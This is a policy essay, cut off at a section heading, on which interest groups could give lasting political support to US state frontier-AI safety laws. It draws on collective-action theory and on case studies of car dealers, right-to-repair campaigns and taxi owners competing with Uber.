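# Which unlikely constituencies could build durable political support for AI safety rules

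## How groups gain political power, and what AI safety rules need

AI safety rules are laws that require the developers of the most capable AI models to guard against severe harm, for instance by testing their models, publishing safety plans, reporting incidents and allowing outside audits. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress had enacted no comprehensive framework for AI by September 2026, so for now the rules come mainly from the states. The state laws apply to a handful of very large companies. Polls regularly find that most American voters favour regulating AI.

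A diffuse majority of voters often loses to a few firms. About 80 percent of both Democrats and Republicans favour stronger background checks on people who buy guns at gun shows, yet Congress has defeated the proposal several times. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a Princeton teaching text on interest groups, concludes from cases like this one that American politicians respond only to organised groups. By its definition, members of an organised group must understand their interests, turn them into a programme that a legislature could enact, act together, and be able to reward politicians who help them and punish those who do not. The National Rifle Association can do all of this, but future victims of gun violence cannot, because they do not yet know who they are. The same is true of future victims of an AI disaster.

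The exception to this rule is that politicians will look after an unorganised public if they expect voters to become angry later and blame them. This gives a technical statute little protection, because a legislature can weaken it through amendments that few voters would hear about.

### Why small groups out-organise large ones

The economist Mancur Olson explained the pattern in 1965. A law that helps an industry helps every firm in it, including firms that gave nothing to the campaign, so each firm does best when the others pay. This free-rider problem worsens as a group grows, because each member's share of the gain shrinks while the cost of the campaign stays the same.

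Suppose that 100 equal firms would together gain $5 million from a law, and that winning the law takes a $1 million campaign. If all of them contributed, each would pay $10,000 and gain $50,000. But a firm that paid nothing while the others contributed would still gain $50,000, and a firm that paid for the whole campaign would lose $950,000, so nobody starts one. If one company owned 25 of the 100 firms, it would gain $1.25 million from the law, so it could pay for the whole campaign itself and still come out $250,000 ahead.

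In Olson's notation, a member will pay for a campaign alone if F, its fraction of the group's gain, exceeds C/V, the campaign's cost divided by the group's total gain. Here C/V is one fifth, so an owner needs more than 20 of the 100 firms. The other 75 firms in the example collect $3.75 million without paying, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small. The industry still lobbies too little. If spending another $500,000 would widen the law and bring the industry a further $1.5 million, the industry as a whole would gain from spending it, but the large owner won't because it would receive only a quarter of the return, $375,000.

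Frontier AI developers are like the owner of the 25 firms, and the people AI safety rules protect are like the 100 separate firms, except that the public numbers in the hundreds of millions.

Olson argued that the large groups that do organise offer selective benefits, which are services that only members receive. These give people a reason to pay dues that has nothing to do with politics. His best example was the American Medical Association. Local medical societies helped members defend themselves against malpractice suits, and doctors outside them could struggle to find expert witnesses or affordable insurance. The association also published a journal, which 89 percent of doctors received according to a Michigan survey that Olson cites. Its lobbying was a by-product of these services. College professors never built a comparable organisation, in Olson's view largely because separate learned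 societies ran their journals and conferences, which left their political association with little to offer except politics.

By the by-product argument, an association that already exists for other reasons can take up AI safety more easily than a new group can organize around it, because the new group must first solve the free-rider problem. But members who stay for the insurance will stay even when they dislike the association's politics, so its leaders can take positions that members merely tolerate. A stance on AI that depends on the preferences of a few officers may not last after they leave.

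Olson's theory predicts less collective action than occurs. The civil rights, environmental and women's movements sustained large organisations for years with few selective benefits, because their members cared about the cause. Anyone who judged parents or churches by Olson's theory alone would dismiss them too early.

### Owners and districts

An interest can be "concentrated" in ownership, when a few firms hold most of an industry's sales, or in geography, when the industry's workers live in a few places. People often don't specify which they mean, though concentrated ownership affects the free-rider problem and geographic concentration affects how many legislators have a reason to care.

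*Economic Geography, Politics, and Policy* (Rickard 2020) shows that a special interest can be small without being local. Most employees of the American steel industry live and work in just three states. The ready-mix concrete industry had only 99,800 employees in 2018, but they work all over the country. Norway's oil industry employs people almost entirely in one electoral district, while its construction industry has workers in all 19. Industries spread out largely because they need to be near their customers, which is why hotels, restaurants and hairdressers are found everywhere.

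An industry can have few or many owners, and in either case it can be local or widespread. A national supermarket chain has one owner and stores in hundreds of districts. Napa Valley wineries are all in one valley but have many owners. Car dealerships also have many owners but operate almost everywhere, and dealers have repeatedly used that presence against carmakers. There are few leading AI developers, and their staff are concentrated in a small number of cities, although their customers are not.

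Political scientists have not settled whether a group gains more influence when its members are spread across a country. Some studies find that groups do best when their members live close together, which makes organising easier, while others find that dispersed groups do better. Rickard argues that the answer depends on a country's electoral system. In the United States, each House member answers to a single district and each state has two senators, so an industry confined to three states gives only six senators a direct reason to listen. Yet steelmakers won tariffs from George W. Bush in 2002 and from Donald Trump in 2018, so a group can overcome the handicap of a narrow base. Geographic spread also does little by itself, since hairdressers, for example, live in every district but seldom decide a vote in Congress.

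### What the laws require

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heavier duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

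According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and limits such risks. Before releasing a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. The legislative record in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the law also protects whistleblowers and sets civil penalties that the Attorney General enforces. An earlier draft would also have required annual independent audits from 2030, according to the same record, but that requirement was dropped.

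New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the new version in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two versions. The amendments removed an annual audit, a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the law's own whistleblower section. They cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later ones from $30 million to $3 million. New York's law is still stricter than California's in some ways. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

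Illinois then restored the audit requirement with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law requires leading developers to undergo annual outside audits of whether they follow their own safety frameworks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) explains.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Ziosi and co-authors for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, describes the bargain behind SB 53, in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies the means to check them. It also stresses that the statute leaves much to officials, including how detailed the frameworks must be and how the state should sort through incident reports. A developer that failed to stop such a law in the legislature can therefore try again, more quietly, while officials implement it.

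Other AI laws address different problems and attract different supporters. Chatbot rules govern how consumer products treat children and other users. Rules on hiring software bind the employers who use it. Copyright disputes concern whether developers must pay for the works they train on, and data center disputes concern land, water and electricity. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) lists children's chatbots, employers' AI systems and the prevention of catastrophe as separate strands of state lawmaking. The separation matters politically because a rule on hiring software applies to thousands of local businesses, while SB 53 applies to almost none.

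Business lobbies already distinguish frontier systems from routine software. In testimony to the New York City Council, Tomkowitz (2026), of the US Chamber of Commerce, cited small businesses' worries and objected that the council's AI bills would cover routine software that poses far less risk than frontier systems. Tomkowitz also cited the RAISE Act in questioning whether the city needed its own bills. Small firms could accept strict duties for frontier developers on the same reasoning, but the Chamber, the best-known organisation that speaks in their name, is using it to oppose other AI rules.

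Pre-emption is when a higher level of government bars a lower one from making or enforcing its own rules. California and Illinois have pre-empted local AI rules (CalMatters; Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and the White House has urged Congress to pre-empt state rules.

### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. He developed the scheme most fully in a 1980 volume for which students went into government agencies to test ideas including the theory that industries capture their regulators. Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation* reports that Wilson thought the prevailing economic theories were misguided. The examples below follow *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*, a Stanford teaching handout, except for Social Security, a standard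 example of the majoritarian type.

| Type of politics | Who bears the costs | Who gets the benefits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Many | Few | River and harbour projects |
| Entrepreneurial | Few | Many | Closing tax loopholes |
| Interest group | Few | Few | Telecommunications rules |
| Majoritarian | Many | Many | Social Security pensions |

AI safety rules belong in the entrepreneurial row. A few developers bear the costs, while everyone gets the benefit, a lower chance of catastrophe, but can't see how much they gain. Wilson's label refers to the political entrepreneurs who take up such causes on the public's behalf. Advocacy groups played this role for SB 53. A California Legislature analysis, *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), names Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sponsors.

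Entrepreneurs can get AI safety laws passed. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously with its audit requirement, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the free-market think tank AEI, calls mandated transparency the right starting point. But these laws cost little by the industry's standards. According to SB 53's preamble, the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, and most of the costlier provisions in California and New York were dropped before the final text. The votes are therefore weak evidence of how a rule that delayed a profitable model would fare.

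Governor Pritzker blamed federal inaction on politicians who are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Legislative capture of that kind means that lawmakers depend so heavily on a group for bills, information or money that policy follows its wishes. Pritzker's accusation does not prove that federal lawmakers are captured in this way.

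*Assessing the Lay of the Land* amends Wilson's grid by replacing "few" and "many" with "organised" and "unorganised", because politics itself shapes who loses and who gains. Supporters of a policy who face an organised opponent can therefore change the contest by organising a group on their own side. A well-designed law may also create its own defenders. For example, firms that earn fees from Illinois's audits will have a reason to oppose repeal.

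Wansley (2015) argues that when powerful private groups oppose a rule that serves the public, the best strategy is sometimes to recruit other private groups to fight for it. Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", an older idea in economics, supports this approach. Baptists wanted bars closed on Sundays for moral reasons, and bootleggers agreed because they could sell liquor while the bars were shut. The Advocates' *Regulation without romance*, published on a libertarian site, claims that social regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it. AI safety rules have plenty of moral supporters. Recruiting groups that would profit from the rules is risky, because they may bend them until they serve little besides those profits.

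### Five tests for a constituency

A constituency here means a group with a shared stake in a policy and some way to make politicians listen. Five tests help judge whether a group could defend AI safety rules.

A group's *stake* depends on what its members would lose if the rules disappeared, and whether they would notice. A large loss to identifiable people moves them to act more readily than a small risk shared by everyone.

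One test is whether the group is already organised, with staff, dues and a reason for members to stay that has nothing to do with AI. Supporters of background checks for gun buyers are sympathetic to the cause but largely lack this kind of organisation.

A group's *reach* is the number of districts where it can send a constituent to meet the legislator. Members spread across both parties' districts count for more than the same number in one city.

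*Fit* means that the most capable models would be safer if the group won everything it wants on AI. Many promising allies fall short on this. A group can fight AI companies hard over jobs, children or electricity prices but have no view on incident reporting, or trade it away for something it values more.

*Staying power* is whether the group will still send somebody to hearings in five years. It matters because decisions about AI safety laws continue after they pass. California's Department of Technology must review every year, starting in January 2027, which models and developers SB 53 should cover. New York's new office will be able to write rules from the same month, and the Illinois audits do not begin until 2028.

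## Car dealers against carmakers

Since the 1950s, American car dealers have held on to state laws that protect them from the companies whose cars they sell. The dealers beat the carmakers in nearly every state legislature, even though the carmakers are far larger and far fewer, which by the free-rider argument should have made them the better lobbyists.

A dealership is usually a franchise. The dealer owns the showroom, buys cars from a manufacturer under a contract and resells them to the public. Franchise laws limit what the manufacturer may do to the dealer, whatever the contract says.

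### How dealers won their laws

Early carmakers sold through dealers, their own stores, travelling salesmen and department stores. As sales grew, they moved towards franchising, which let them use other people's capital to pay for showrooms. By the 1930s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated the market, while most dealers ran small family firms. Crane (2016), in *Tesla, Dealer Franchise Laws, and the Politics of Crony Capitalism*, describes how one-sided the contracts became. During the Depression Henry Ford kept the factories running at full speed and allegedly forced dealers to take cars they could not sell, threatening to cut off their supply if they refused. A Senate committee reported in 1956 that the typical contract did not oblige the manufacturer to supply any cars at all, and let it end the franchise at will.

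The dealers had organised before most of this happened. In 1917 thirty Chicago dealers went to Congress to argue that cars were not luxuries. They won a 40 percent cut in the luxury tax and went on to found the National Automobile Dealers Association, according to Lau's *Dormant No More*. State associations followed. *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry* (Moshary and Slattery, 2024) puts their average founding date at 1934 and notes that most of them are older than the franchise laws they helped to pass.

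Dealers won little from Congress and more from state legislatures. The dealers encouraged a Federal Trade Commission investigation, but in its 1939 report the commission accused them of fixing and padding prices, and found that manufacturers' pressure on dealers had produced competition that helped buyers. In 1956 Congress gave dealers a right to sue a manufacturer that broke or ended a franchise in bad faith. All 50 states now have franchise laws, which commonly stop a manufacturer from forcing cars on a dealer and restrict its freedom to end a franchise. In many states a manufacturer that wants to open a new dealership must first prove that it will not take sales from an existing one. Many states also bar manufacturers from selling directly to the public, because legislators feared that a carmaker with its own stores would undercut the dealers who had built up its brand.

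Dealers have also won in Washington when Congress was already writing a large bill. In 2009 General Motors and Chrysler, then close to bankruptcy, planned to drop about 2,200 dealerships, according to *State Franchise Laws, Dealer Terminations, and the Auto Crisis* (Lafontaine and Scott Morton, 2010). Congress responded by giving the dealers a right to arbitration. The Mercatus Center, which counts 2,789 affected dealerships, reports that 1,575 dealers filed for arbitration. Arbitrators sided with the manufacturer in 111 cases and with the dealer in 55, and the parties settled or dropped the rest. The law therefore gave most of these dealers bargaining power but did not guarantee that they would get their franchises back.

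A year later, the Dodd-Frank Act created a federal bureau to regulate consumer lending. Dealers arrange a large share of American car loans, yet section 1029 of the act puts most of them outside the bureau's authority. President Obama had objected to this exemption, as had the Defense Department because of abusive loans to soldiers. The exemption does not cover dealers who lend their own money and keep the loans, or banks that buy loans from dealers. Congress therefore regulated the large lenders but spared most of the local businesses that sell their loans. The dealers' national association has since spent millions opposing emissions rules and consumer protections, according to the Revolving Door Project's *The Lobbying Behemoth Vying to Pollute the Air and Scam the Public* (2025).

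### Tesla's attempt to sell directly

In 2012, Tesla began selling its Model S through its own showrooms. Elon Musk argued that dealers could not explain the advantages of electric cars without criticising the petrol cars that made up most of their business. Dealers also had a financial reason to prefer petrol cars, because these need more servicing and dealers earn better margins on service than on new cars.

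Courts tended to rule that laws written to protect dealers from their own manufacturer did not apply to a manufacturer that had no dealers. A New York court dismissed the dealers' challenge in 2013, and the highest court in Massachusetts did the same in September 2014, observing that legislators had passed the ban as part of a "Dealers' Bill of Rights". Delaware's Supreme Court later reached a similar result, as InsideEVs reports.

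The dealers did better with legislators. Michigan's law barred a manufacturer from selling new cars to the public except through "its franchised dealers", and Tesla could argue that the clause did not apply to a company that had no franchised dealers. About two weeks after the Massachusetts ruling, a Michigan senator offered a floor amendment to a bill about titling fees. The amendment struck out the word "its" and made a few other small changes. Crane writes that the senator had reportedly taken campaign money from dealers and was married to an employee of a firm that lobbied for them. The bill passed both chambers with one vote against. The chair of the Democratic caucus later said its members had no idea Tesla was the target. Governor Rick Snyder, who had once run a computer company that sold only directly to customers, signed the bill shortly before an election. A developer that wanted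 to weaken an AI safety law could use the same method, since few legislators would notice one changed word in a definition.

In North Carolina the dealers' bill failed after Tesla took the governor and the House speaker for test drives, and similar bills stalled in Missouri and Minnesota. New Jersey compromised by allowing Tesla four stores, Ohio three and Pennsylvania five. Texas let Tesla show cars in shopping malls, but the staff could not quote a price. In 2014 Washington State wrote an exception that only Tesla could qualify for.

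In Louisiana, licensed dealers dominate the regulator, the state's Motor Vehicle Commission. In 2024 a federal appeals court allowed Tesla to pursue a claim that the commission was biased against it (ABC News' *Tesla lawsuit challenging Louisiana ban on direct car sales from plants revived*). Tesla later settled, CBT News reports.

By March 2025, twelve states still banned anyone except franchised dealers from selling new electric cars, and sixteen more restricted such sales, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Backlash Sours Democrats on Tesla Bid for Direct Sales* (2025). After Tesla's Elon Musk allied himself with Donald Trump, Democrats in New York and Washington State backed away from bills that would have loosened the limits. According to Fortune (2025), a politician who had once supported Tesla promoted a New York plan to take away the company's exemption and offer it to rivals such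 as Rivian and Lucid. Tesla had relied on individual politicians who liked electric cars, and it had no equivalent of the dealers' membership in each state.

### Why legislators listen

The United States had 16,773 franchised dealerships in 2022. Moshary and Slattery report that dealerships employ about 1.1 million people, roughly 8 percent of retail workers, at an average wage just under $80,000. Many owners are among the country's highest earners, which makes them prominent in small towns. Carmakers, by contrast, have plants in relatively few states and even fewer municipalities. Crane notes that every congressional district contains many dealers, and expects this to make a federal law against the direct-sales bans hard to pass.

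Dealers also collect between 10 and 20 percent of state sales tax, about $104 billion a year. Lafontaine and Scott Morton put the share at about 20 percent and treat it as a main reason for dealers' influence over legislatures. A state would lose less than this without dealers, because car buyers owe the tax to the state where they live, wherever they buy. The state could still collect it on a car that Tesla sold directly. Even so, dealers can cite the large figure when they lobby legislators.

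Each state has at least one dealer association, and these associations lobby in 98 percent of the years for which Moshary and Slattery have records. They account for 90 percent of the industry's lobbying in the average state. In states with only one association, over 80 percent of dealers belong. A dealer who sells 500 cars a year pays dues of about $915 and receives training, advice on state rules and help with employee insurance. Olson thought selective benefits like these, which only members receive, kept large groups together.

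Dealers spend a modest sum on lobbying, about $250,000 a year in the average state, ranking 72nd among 308 industries. They spend around ten times as much on lobbying as on campaign contributions. In Pennsylvania, the dealers' association spent almost $6 million on lobbying from 2011 to 2020 and $1.2 million on legislative campaigns. That would be a small expense for a leading AI developer, so money alone can't explain the dealers' record.

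### What happened when dealers merged

If the associations had fully solved the free-rider problem, the number of dealership owners would make little difference to lobbying. Moshary and Slattery tested this with records from the 27 states that make lobbyists disclose their clients and their pay. In each state they looked for the largest one-year jump in the number of dealerships under a single owner. On average, the owner bought seven or eight dealerships. They then compared the combined lobbying of the state association and the merging firms in the four years before and after the purchase. Their main sample contains 28 mergers, and their method accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

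Lobbying rose by 55 to 70 percent after a merger. (These percentages are logarithmic approximations, and the exact upper figure is close to a doubling.) In the average state, the increase was $135,000 to $175,000 a year, roughly the cost of one more lobbyist. The associations' revenue rose by about $120,000 a year, which suggests that the enlarged firms gave more to the associations rather than only hiring their own lobbyists.

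Something else, such as a change in the car business, could have caused both the mergers and the lobbying. State borders offered a way to check. If New York cuts its sales tax on cars, an owner with dealerships in Buffalo and Rochester benefits at all of them. An owner near New York City benefits less, because many customers live in New Jersey or Connecticut and pay tax there. If mergers raise lobbying by easing the free-rider problem, a merger inside one state should raise it more than a merger in a market that crosses a state border.

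The results mostly fit. Lobbying rose by 78 percent after mergers in interior markets, while the authors find no meaningful rise after mergers in border markets, but the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. A related test gives firmer support. It scores each state by how far its local car markets lie within its own borders, and lobbying rose significantly more in states with higher scores. But the estimated rise is still 55 percent in New York, which has a low score, compared with 89 percent in Texas, which has the highest possible score. The evidence is therefore too weak to conclude that lobbying doesn't rise after border mergers.

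Two further checks support this. When the same buyers made their largest purchases in other states, lobbying in the original state did not rise significantly, so growth alone is a poor explanation. In the states with high scores, dealers and regional associations outside the merger became about 17 percentage points less likely to lobby for themselves, apparently because they left the work to the enlarged firm and the state association.

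The extra lobbying may also have changed laws. In the six states that record which bills the dealers supported, Moshary and Slattery estimate that a merger raised the chance that such a bill would pass by 7.2 percentage points, from about 45 percent. This estimate deserves less weight than the lobbying result.

It describes a state whose score is typical of the six. The average passage rate across all six did not change. The rate rose in Montana, Nebraska and Wisconsin and fell in Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts, although Colorado's car markets lie entirely within the state.

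The authors also estimate what the better coordination was worth to dealers in the year after a merger. Dealers support 7.2 bills a year in a typical state, which happens to match the 7.2-point rise in the passage rate:

7.2 bills × 0.072 × $5.42 million per bill ≈ $2.8 million

Moshary and Slattery infer the $5.42 million from what the associations spend, assuming that an association keeps lobbying until another dollar would bring its members only a dollar in expected profit. Spending of about $36,000 a bill then implies that a typical bill is worth some $271,000 a year to the industry. They treat that income as permanent and discount future years at 5 percent a year, which makes it worth 20 times as much, or $5.42 million. That equals about $22 for each new car sold, or 3 to 6 percent of the dealer's profit on a $35,000 car. They think the estimate is too low, since their main finding is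 that associations lobby less than would be best for their members.

Having thousands of owners is thus a handicap for the dealers, and even old associations with high membership only partly offset it. The dealers' advantage more likely comes from their reach and their importance to local economies. Moshary and Slattery did not test that directly, because they compared dealers only with other dealers. Supporters of AI safety rules therefore have reason not to count small firms as allies merely because there are many of them.

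### Reach or intensity

A simpler explanation is that dealers care more about direct sales than car buyers do. Law & Liberty's *Interest Groups and the Rise, or Decline, of the American Nation* cites polls in which at least 80 percent of respondents thought Tesla should be able to sell directly. The essay argues that dealers will base their votes on that issue, while buyers who agree with Tesla will base theirs on something else.

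Washington State provides some evidence for this. In 2026 electric-car makers could threaten a ballot initiative on direct sales alone. Sidley's *Washington State Allows Direct Sales of Electric Vehicles* reports that the dealers negotiated a compromise, at least partly to avoid the vote. They gave up very little, because the new exception covers only American companies that make only electric cars, have never had a franchised dealer, and had a service centre in the state and 300 cars registered there before 2026.

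Intensity explains why dealers beat car buyers, but not why they beat carmakers. Franchise laws cut into manufacturers' profits, and Lafontaine and Scott Morton think the laws probably contributed to Detroit's loss of market share. General Motors and Ford therefore had strong reasons to care, and with so few firms they had less of a free-rider problem. Unlike the dealers, though, they lacked a presence in most legislative districts. This suggests that reach mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because the dealers of the 1950s also had a good case that manufacturers had mistreated them.

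The Tesla disputes are weaker evidence of the dealers' reach than they appear, because Tesla was often fighting large manufacturers as well as scattered local businesses. General Motors and Ford supported the dealers in Michigan, and General Motors urged Ohio's governor to oppose Tesla's exemption because it would give a competitor an advantage.

Dealers do not spend most of their effort fighting carmakers. Of the 57 dealer-backed bills that Moshary and Slattery studied in Colorado, Iowa and Wisconsin, all of which met organised opposition, unions opposed 39 percent, consumer groups 37 percent and manufacturers only 14 percent. Of the bills that dealers supported before the mergers, fewer than half became law, so even a powerful group can lose often.

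The older conflict continues too. In 2025 the carmakers' trade group criticised franchise laws in a letter to the Justice Department. A dealers' magazine from The NewsLink Group (2025) warned members in Mississippi that the letter could lead to federal pre-emption, and urged them to stay active with officials in Washington and at home. CBT News reported in November 2026 that four carmakers had since sued New Jersey over a law on what they must pay dealers for warranty and recall repairs.

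### What car buyers pay

Dealers now defend the franchise laws as consumer protection. *Get the Facts*, from the National Automobile Dealers Association (NADA), argues that competition between dealers stops a manufacturer from setting one price nationwide, and that somebody has to pay for showrooms and service centres whoever owns them. A 2016 study by the Phoenix Center, a think tank, concluded that the laws lower prices (*State Franchise Laws Benefit Consumers, Economic Analysis Concludes*, Auto Dealer Today, 2016).

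Most of the other evidence suggests that the laws raise prices. Lafontaine and Scott Morton conclude that they raise both distribution costs and retail prices. Against the dealers' argument about competition, Crane notes that a manufacturer with market power can already use it to raise the wholesale price, so a separate dealer may only add a second markup. However, Moshary and Slattery know of no recent studies that measured the effect on prices, and the work they cite dates from the 1980s.

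The largest current estimate is $3,934 to $4,992 on a $50,000 car, from *The Middleman Tax on Car Buyers*, a brief by ICLE, a think tank that wants the direct-sales bans repealed. The brief scales up to current prices a Goldman Sachs estimate from 2000, which found that a complete move to direct sales of cars built to order would save $2,225 on a $26,000 car. Repeal would probably save buyers less, because some manufacturers would keep their dealers. Fisker, an electric-car start-up, tried running its own stores in 2023 and then decided that dealers were cheaper, according to Lau.

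Even judges who uphold the bans doubt that they help buyers. In September 2026 a federal appeals court rejected Lucid's challenge to the Texas ban because earlier rulings left it little choice. Higginbotham (2026) wrote the court's opinion in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston* and a separate one objecting that Lucid had done none of the things the law was meant to prevent. Chief Judge Jennifer Elrod agreed that the rules did not seem to rest on a legitimate concern for consumers. The Texas Automobile Dealers Association had joined the case to defend the ban, which remains in force.

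## Repair shops, taxi owners and the wider record of dispersed business

Other scattered local businesses have had more mixed results than the car dealers. Since 2012, independent repair shops and farmers have won laws and settlements that make manufacturers share parts, manuals and software. Over roughly the same years, taxi owners lost most of their protection from competition as Uber and Lyft expanded.

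### The right to repair

A modern tractor may shut down after an emissions fault and stay off until someone clears the fault with the manufacturer's diagnostic software. If only authorised dealers have the full software, a farmer mid-harvest has to wait for a dealer. Right-to-repair laws require manufacturers to supply owners and independent shops with what they need for repairs, on fair terms. Manufacturers object that this would expose their intellectual property, make products less safe and complicate warranties.

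Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026), a law firm's guide for manufacturers, traces the campaign back more than 20 years to independent car mechanics who wanted access to carmakers' diagnostic systems. Their breakthrough came in Massachusetts in 2012, when about 86 percent of voters backed a ballot initiative. Two years later the carmakers' trade associations signed a national agreement with repair organisations, modelled on the Massachusetts law, apparently to head off stricter laws elsewhere. The win in one state therefore led to access for mechanics across the country. In 2020 Massachusetts voters extended the law to data that cars transmit wirelessly, and the carmakers sued. A federal judge dismissed their remaining claims in February 2025, and their appeal was still pending in July 2026.

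Makers of phones, laptops and appliances held out longer. *Texas Is Fixin’ to Fix Repair*, by iFixit, a repair company that campaigns for these laws, dates the first American right-to-repair bill for electronics to 2014. New York passed the first such law only at the end of 2022. According to the Repair Association's *Right to Repair Legislation*, campaigners worked through the states because most repair restrictions come from contracts, which state law governs.

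Faegre Drinker counted seven states with some kind of repair law in September 2024 and 13 in July 2026. Legislators from both parties have voted for these laws. In 2025 the Texas bill passed the House 126–0 and the Senate 31–0, and Heise's *First Republican state to introduce right to repair* treats its passage as the moment Republican states joined in. Kansas followed in April 2026. Two months later, in a memorandum on the "freedom to fix", President Trump told the Environmental Protection Agency to clarify what repairs owners may make to emissions systems.

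The lopsided votes partly reflect how much the sponsors gave away. Faegre Drinker's guide describes these concessions, among others:

| State | What the law covers | Exemptions and weak points |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Electronics | Exempts cars and medical devices; penalty of $500 per violation |
| Minnesota | Electronics | Exempts cars, medical equipment and farm equipment |
| California | Electronics | Exempts farm, construction and mining equipment |
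| Colorado | Electronics, farm equipment, powered wheelchairs | No civil penalties, so owners have to sue |
| Texas | Electronics | Manufacturer may offer a refund or replacement instead |
| Kansas | Electronics | Same alternative as Texas; the state can seek a court order but no fines |

Colorado is still the only state whose repair law covers farm equipment. Governor Jared Polis signed the farm equipment part in April 2023, as Farm Action's *Colorado Governor Signs Nation’s First Agricultural Right to Repair Bill into Law* (2023) announced. Deere, the tractor maker, called the law unnecessary and warned of unintended consequences. Alberta Farmer Express' *Colorado’s ag equipment right-to-repair bill signed into law* reports a 46–14 vote in the state Senate, but the Senate has only 35 members, so the figure is probably from the House.

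One reason other states did not follow may be a deal that farm organisations had already made. In 2023 the American Farm Bureau Federation signed an agreement with Deere that promised farmers access to tools and manuals. Four leading manufacturers made such agreements, and in return the organisations that signed promised not to support laws that went further. Kevin O'Reilly of the consumer group US PIRG objected that farmers still lacked what they needed, according to RFD-TV's *How ‘right to repair’ is progressing across the U.S*. An AI developer could offer a trade association the same bargain, making voluntary safety commitments if the association stays silent on a bill.

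Farmers eventually got more from the courts than from most legislatures. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and two states, later joined by three more, sued Deere for monopolising the repair of its large tractors and combines. A settlement announced in July 2026 requires Deere, for ten years, to give farmers and independent shops the same repair resources as its authorised dealers. Deere must also share any new resource once more than half of those dealers have it. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, had opposed filing the suit but praised the result. Deere also agreed to pay $99 million in a private class action, though a class member's objection was still pending in July. In *Farmers Are Getting Control Of Their Equipment Back*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Liu and Trendacosta (2026) call the outcome a major win for farmers.

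Local businesses had interests on both sides of the repair campaign, since Deere's authorised dealers stood to lose repair work to independent repairers. The campaign therefore does not show that local business as a whole can beat manufacturers. It also had an advantage that supporters of AI safety rules lack. An owner who cannot get a part finds out at once that the manufacturer is breaking the law, whereas hardly anyone would notice if an AI developer stopped reporting incidents.

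### How taxi owners lost to Uber and Lyft

Taxi owners had a large stake. In New York a yellow cab needs a medallion, a city permit that the owner can sell or lease to another driver. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) describes a driver who bought one with a partner for $910,013 and expected it to pay for retirement. By the end of 2014 medallion prices were falling fast. A year later some owners said in court papers that the resale market was "frozen".

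Uber and Lyft often started service in a city before it was legal. They attracted passengers with free rides and offered to pay drivers' fines. Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues (2018), in *Uber State Interference*, documented these methods for two worker-advocacy groups that oppose them. By their account, Uber had more than 12,000 drivers in Philadelphia while still operating there illegally. Pennsylvania's utility regulator sought to fine Uber $11.3 million and settled for $3.5 million.

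The companies then asked their customers to lobby. In January 2016, commissioners in Miami-Dade County were choosing between rules that would treat taxis and ride-hailing more alike and rules closer to what Uber wanted. Uber emailed every rider in the area with the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade" and a link that let them write to a commissioner in one click. Uber copied the commission's chair, who had backed the stricter proposal, on every message to the other commissioners, and the chair then withdrew the proposal.

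Such messages often told riders that officials wanted to force the service out, when they were proposing safety checks or enforcing existing law. AI developers could contact their users in the same way, and few users would check whether a safety bill threatened the product.

Customers did not always side with the companies. In Austin the companies spent $8.6 million on a ballot campaign against the city's rules, which included fingerprint checks for drivers. Voters kept the rules in May 2016, and both companies stopped service two days later. A year later the Texas legislature passed HB 100, which overrode the rules in Austin, Houston, Galveston and other cities. Uber had 26 lobbyists working on the bill. Austin's mayor and representatives of Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio testified against it.

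By January 2018, according to Borkholder and colleagues, 41 states had taken away some or all of their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. That count includes laws that restrict cities only by implication. OnLabor's *State TNC and MC Legislation* notes that most of the laws exempt airports and a few exempt large cities. Illinois, by contrast, barred cities only from setting rules weaker than the state's. New York City, which kept its powers, capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles in August 2018, too late to help owners who had bought taxi medallions when prices were near their peak.

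Drivers also lobbied on the companies' side, but they gained less from it than riders did. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* (Collier, Dubal and Carter, 2018) describes Uber as a surrogate for drivers and riders, who had no independent power. Riders kept a service they liked, but 25 of the state laws presumed or declared that drivers were not employees, which can leave drivers without a minimum wage or unemployment insurance. Borkholder and colleagues found no public hearing on the 2017 bills in Florida and Texas at which legislators or the companies raised drivers' employment status. Small businesses that rely on AI tools could end up in a similar position if they let developers organise them.

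### Why the taxi trade failed

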